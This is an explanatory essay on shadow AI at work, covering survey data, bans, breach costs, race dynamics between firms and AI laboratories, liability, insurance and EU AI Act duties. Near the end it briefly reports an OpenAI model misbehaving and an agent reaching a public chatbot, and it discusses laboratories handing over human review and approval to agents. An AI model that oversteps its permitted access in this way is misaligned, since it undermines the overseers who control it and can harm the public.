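Shadow AI is AI that employees use for work without the organisation's approval or knowledge. An adjuster at the insurer might paste a customer's medical report into a free chatbot to get a summary. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), which presents a tool for finding unapproved agents on company computers, cites a 2025 study of 48,000 people worldwide. In that study, 44% admitted using AI in ways that broke their employer's policies.

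Several technology companies have run their own surveys. Help Net Security covers Lenovo's in *Shadow AI risks deepen as 31% of users get no employer training* and TrustedTech's in *Turns out the C-suite loves shadow AI*. IT Brief covers BlackFog's in *Shadow AI use surges as staff trade security for speed* (2026), and HRreview covers PagerDuty's in *Staff turn to unauthorised AI as demand outpaces workplace policies*.

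| Survey | Who answered | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenovo | 6,000 full-time employees of large organisations | Using AI outside the IT department's influence and governance | Between a fifth and a third |
| TrustedTech | Employees in the US and UK | Using unapproved AI tools | 65% of decision-makers, 31% of other employees |
| BlackFog | 2,000 employees in the US and UK | Using AI tools that the employer has not approved | 49% |
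| PagerDuty | Office professionals | Having used AI at work despite believing that company policy did not permit it | Two-thirds |

The results differ partly because the surveys asked different questions. Someone who once asked a forbidden chatbot to shorten an email counts in PagerDuty's figure but may not count in Lenovo's. People may hide their AI use from surveys as well as from their managers.

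Verizon's 2026 data breach report found that 45% of employees regularly used AI on company devices, with or without permission, and that 67% of users reached AI services through non-corporate accounts, according to National Law Review's *Shadow AI Continues to Expose Company IP* (2026). If the 67% applies to the 45%, about 30% of all employees used AI through such accounts, which is within Lenovo's range, though some may have had their employer's permission. The evidence suggests that shadow AI is common at most large companies, but no single percentage is very reliable.

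### Bans, slow approval and poor tools

Bans do not stop everyone. Security Magazine's *28% of Employees Would Use AI at Work Even if Banned* (2025) reports that 28% of US desk workers with degrees who had already used AI for work would still use it under a ban. In TrustedTech's survey, nearly a third of employees said they would carry on even if they could face disciplinary action. But on these figures, around 70% did not say they would defy a ban.

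Whether a ban makes a company safer depends on how risky the remaining use is. Suppose 600 employees use AI, 500 with an approved tool and 100 with unapproved ones. The company bans all AI, and 30% of the 600 carry on in secret. The number of users falls by 70%, but the number using unapproved tools rises from 100 to 180. If each of them poses x times the risk of someone using the approved tool, total risk goes from 500 + 100x to 180x. The ban increases total risk only if x is greater than 6.25. That is plausible for staff who handle medical reports, but much less so for staff who reword invitations.

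A ban can also harm some employees far more than others. *"Game Changer" or "Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance"?* (2025) is based on interviews with blind and low-vision software professionals, some of whom worked under total bans. Three used AI anyway on personal laptops. One described having to choose between using it secretly and being slower. Another, who sometimes managed colleagues, had "turned a blind eye" to other people's use. These are only a few people with a particular need for the tools, but their employers probably did not consider them when writing the bans.

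Slow approval is another reason employees use unapproved tools. In OneTrust's survey, as Help Net Security reports, 33% of respondents said employees had done so because approved options or processes were not available quickly enough. This does not mean the approved tools were worse. Respondents answered for their organisations, so the figure is not the share of employees who used unapproved tools. In the same survey, 96% said governance had slowed, paused or complicated at least one AI project. The most common causes of delay were data quality, access, privacy and security, so a shorter approval form would not have solved most of these problems.

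Many employees have no approved tool worth using. HCAMag's *Unsanctioned AI use outpaces employer guidance, data shows* reports a survey in which 52% of workers said their employer supplied no AI tools or only free public ones. TrustedTech's respondents likewise said approved tools were missing or did not meet their needs. However, a company cannot end shadow AI just by buying a licence. Of the people in the 48,000-person study who used AI at work, 70% used free public tools and 42% used tools from their employer, so at least 12% used both.

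Some employees don't know they are breaking a rule. Fortune (2026) reports research by the software company WalkMe in which 34% of workers did not know which tools their employer had approved, and only 21% had ever received a warning about AI policy. Yet 78% of executives wanted to discipline people for using shadow AI. A clear list of approved tools would take less effort than discipline and probably do more good.

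The executives could also start with their own use of unapproved tools. In TrustedTech's survey, decision-makers were about twice as likely as other staff to use them, although they are best placed to get a tool approved. Slow approval cannot fully explain that, and senior people may care less about the risk. TechIntelPro reports that 69% of presidents and top executives in one survey put speed ahead of privacy or security, compared with 37% of administrative staff. TechRadar's *'Intentionally hide using AI'* reports that 81% of workers believed their leaders followed different standards.

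The best-supported explanations for why employees use outside AI services are that approved tools are missing or slow, but nearly all the evidence comes from people describing their own or their colleagues' motives. A company could learn more by randomly choosing some departments to get a good approved tool within two weeks while the others wait three months, then comparing how much traffic each group sends to outside AI services.

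The risk of shadow AI doesn't justify giving an agent the power to make payments. An employee with a free chatbot can leak a medical report but cannot pay thousands of claims overnight, so the insurer can approve a drafting tool quickly and hold back its payment agents without creating much shadow AI. The distinction is less clear when an employee installs an unapproved agent on a work computer, because the agent may be able to do whatever the employee can. The company then needs to limit the employee's own access.

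### What shadow AI costs

The most widely reported estimate of the cost comes from IBM (2026), which sponsors an annual study by the Ponemon Institute. The latest edition covers 602 organisations that had data breaches between March 2025 and February 2026. The breaches cost $4.99 million on average. ComplexDiscovery's *Policy without control* reports that breaches involving shadow AI cost more, averaging $5.39 million, up from $4.63 million a year earlier. Baker Donelson's *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* gives the same figures.

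The $400,000 difference understates the extra cost of breaches that involved shadow AI, because the overall average includes them. If they made up 43% of all breaches, the rest cost about $4.7 million on average, or about $700,000 less. IBM's 2025 study put the extra cost at $670,000, but that figure is for organisations with high levels of shadow AI, so the two aren't directly comparable.

The 43% is uncertain. ComplexDiscovery describes it as a share of the organisations in the sample, and Cybersecurity Dive as a share of security incidents. Either way, it was 20% the year before. Employees may have used more shadow AI, or companies may have got better at finding it. The sample also changed, since Ponemon draws a new one each year. Only 29% of the organisations regularly audited for unapproved AI, down from 34%, so many may have missed some of it.

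ComplexDiscovery lists further limits. Ponemon did not choose the organisations at random, estimated costs instead of taking them from financial records, and did not check how organisations that declined to take part might differ. Companies that tolerate shadow AI may also have weaker security, which would make their breaches more expensive whatever tools their staff used.

IBM's study covers only organisations that were breached, so it cannot show whether shadow AI makes a breach more likely, or by how much. Suppose a company has a 5% chance of a breach each year. If shadow AI raises the cost of a breach from $4.7 million to $5.4 million, the expected yearly loss rises by $35,000, from $235,000 to $270,000. If it also raises the chance of a breach to 6%, the expected loss rises by a further $54,000, to $324,000. In this example, the one-point increase in likelihood would add more to the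 expected loss than the higher cost per breach.

### What a few months' delay costs

The evidence that organisations lose benefits by holding back is also weaker than it first appears. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports McKinsey's survey of 1,719 people in May and June. Among respondents at organisations with annual revenue above $1 billion, 40% said they were scaling AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier, while the share at smaller organisations stayed at 22%. Yet 37% of all respondents attributed some operating profit to AI, about the same as the year before.

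The 37% covers companies of every size, so it does not show that large companies earned nothing from scaling up their agents. Weighted by the number of respondents in each group, the share of all organisations scaling agents rose by only about five percentage points. Even if all these additional organisations had started to profit from AI, the 37% would have risen by about five points, and two random samples of this size can differ by about three points through chance alone. The figure also leaves out the size of each company's gain, so it would not change if a company's AI profits doubled. Some benefits may also take more than a year to appear.

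The survey still suggests that a short delay would cost most companies little profit. Suppose a company makes $100 million in profit a year and AI would add 1%. A three-month delay that simply postpones the gain would cost $250,000, or $1.25 million if AI would add 5%. Only 6% of respondents attributed at least 5% of operating profit to AI and described its value as significant.

That small group of 92 respondents was much more likely than the others to be scaling agents, and also more likely to be working on risks such as unauthorised or unintended actions. A company can therefore profit from AI and govern it carefully. Tinkoff and colleagues cannot show whether one causes the other, and well-run companies may be better at both.

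Profit doesn't measure some of what people lose when an organisation holds back on AI, such as customers' longer waits for insurance payments and the time AI would have saved employees. In McKinsey's survey, 80% of respondents said AI had made them personally more productive.

Delay can also increase risk when AI is part of a company's defences. In IBM's study, organisations that used AI and automation extensively in security had average breach costs of $4 million and resolved breaches in 215 days, compared with $5.93 million and 280 days for those that used none. ComplexDiscovery points out that organisations with mature security may both buy these tools and contain breaches faster for other reasons. Even so, a company has less reason to hold back a tool that scans its logs for intruders than one that issues refunds, provided the scanner can't change anything.

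### Why competitors keep expanding

A firm loses much more from a delay if its customers leave for a faster competitor and never return. This can push a firm to expand even when it would prefer that everyone went slower. Suppose two firms each earn $10 million a year. A firm that expands its AI use while the other holds back takes $3 million of the other's business, but can expect to lose $2 million from accidents. If both expand, neither takes business from the other, and each can still expect to lose $2 million from accidents. The table shows what each firm can expect to earn, in millions of dollars.

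| | Firm B holds back | Firm B expands |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A holds back | A: 10, B: 10 | A: 7, B: 11 |
| Firm A expands | A: 11, B: 7 | A: 8, B: 8 |

A and B each earn $1 million more by expanding, whatever the other does. Both therefore expand and earn $8 million each, although they would earn $10 million each if both held back. If only A holds back, it loses business and B has the accidents anyway.

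The result depends on the numbers, because a firm gains from expanding only if the business it would win is worth more than what it expects to pay for accidents. If expansion won $1 million of business, each firm would do better to hold back, whatever the other did. Since so few companies in McKinsey's survey report large profits from AI, many managers who feel forced to keep up may be overestimating what they would lose by waiting six months.

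AI laboratories have better reason to fear falling behind. Pistillo and colleagues quote the companies' expectation that, once models help to build their successors, an early advantage could grow "into a durable lead in AI itself". They add that holding back sacrifices more speed as automation spreads. Suppose a research project consists of five tasks that each take people 20 hours, and agents can do any of them almost instantly. Handing over the first task cuts the project from 100 hours to 80, making it 25% faster. Handing over the fourth cuts it from 40 hours to 20, making it twice as fast. A laboratory under pressure therefore has most to gain from handing over the last tasks that people keep, such as review and approval.

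Competitors can sometimes restrain each other without an agreement. If the two firms face the same choice every year, a firm that expands gains $1 million in the first year. But once its rival responds by expanding too, it earns $2 million less every year than if both had kept holding back. A firm that cares about the next few years will therefore hold back. This works only if each firm can see what the other is doing. It also fails if an early lead settles the contest, because the rival then has no later chance to respond.

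Both conditions are doubtful for AI laboratories. Pistillo and colleagues write that the laboratories voluntarily and sporadically disclose how far they have handed research to AI agents, and that each uses its own measures. They want a US standards centre, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, to set a minimum standard for such reports. They want the reports to inform policymakers, but if some were public, a laboratory that held back could also check whether its rivals were doing the same.

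Laboratories sometimes stop despite the competition, as OpenAI did when its long-running model misbehaved and again after an agent reached a public chatbot in September. In both cases, OpenAI had already found a fault in its own systems. A company in that position may expect another incident to harm it more than losing a few weeks' lead would, in which case stopping is in its interest even if its rivals continue. These pauses are good evidence that a laboratory will stop to repair a fault it has seen, but much weaker evidence that one would hold back because of a danger that has not yet appeared, or stay stopped for a year while a competitor moved ahead.

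A pause also requires someone with the authority to order it. Pistillo and colleagues report that, for now, people at the laboratories make the most important decisions, such as whether to approve a release.

### Liability, insurance and the EU AI Act

Governments can change the payoffs directly. Suppose each firm that expands causes $2 million of harm to people outside it and pays for none of it. If the law makes it pay in full, a firm that expands alone earns $9 million instead of $11 million, and two firms that both expand earn $6 million each. Each firm then does better by holding back, whatever its rival does. Neither has to trust the other, and either can still expand if it finds controls that prevent enough of the harm.

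In this example, liability deters firms from expanding only if they expect to pay more than $1 million. If 40% of the harm leads to a successful claim, the expected bill is $800,000 and both firms will still expand. Liability is especially hard to apply to silent failures. If an agent wrongly rejects a job applicant, the applicant will probably never find out, so will not sue. A small firm may also be unable to pay for a very large accident, which leaves it with little reason to guard against one.

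Insurance can make sure that victims get paid, but it can weaken clients' incentive to be careful if they all pay the same premium. An insurer could instead charge less to a firm that limits its agents' permissions, passes a seeded-error test run by outsiders, and can stop a faulty agent within minutes. The firm would then save money as soon as it improved its controls. Setting the price is difficult because severe failures are too rare to provide much data, and one fault could produce claims from hundreds of clients at once if they run agents on the same model.

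Article 26 of the European Union's AI Act sets duties in advance for deployers, the organisations that use a high-risk AI system. A deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. If it has reason to think the system poses a risk, it must suspend its use and tell the authorities and the provider that developed it. A company that breaks these rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Because the duties also bind its competitors in the same market, a company that pays for proper oversight is less likely to lose business to one that does not.

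ComplexDiscovery reports that an amending law postponed these duties when it took effect on 27 July 2026. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to systems covered by Annex I, such as AI in machinery or medical devices. ComplexDiscovery warns companies against treating the delay as relief, because compiling an inventory of AI systems takes a long time and a company cannot document a system it has not found. Shadow AI makes the inventory harder to compile. Until the new dates, a company that does this work early may bear a cost that its competitors can put off.

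The Act also leaves gaps. It sets no maximum workload for the people who oversee a system, so a company could appoint trained reviewers and still give them too many cases. Many ordinary business agents, including one that issues refunds for an online shop, are unlikely to count as high-risk. Annex III covers AI that public authorities use to reduce or reclaim welfare benefits, but a system as simple as Robodebt would probably fall outside the Act, which is not meant to cover software that only follows rules written by people.
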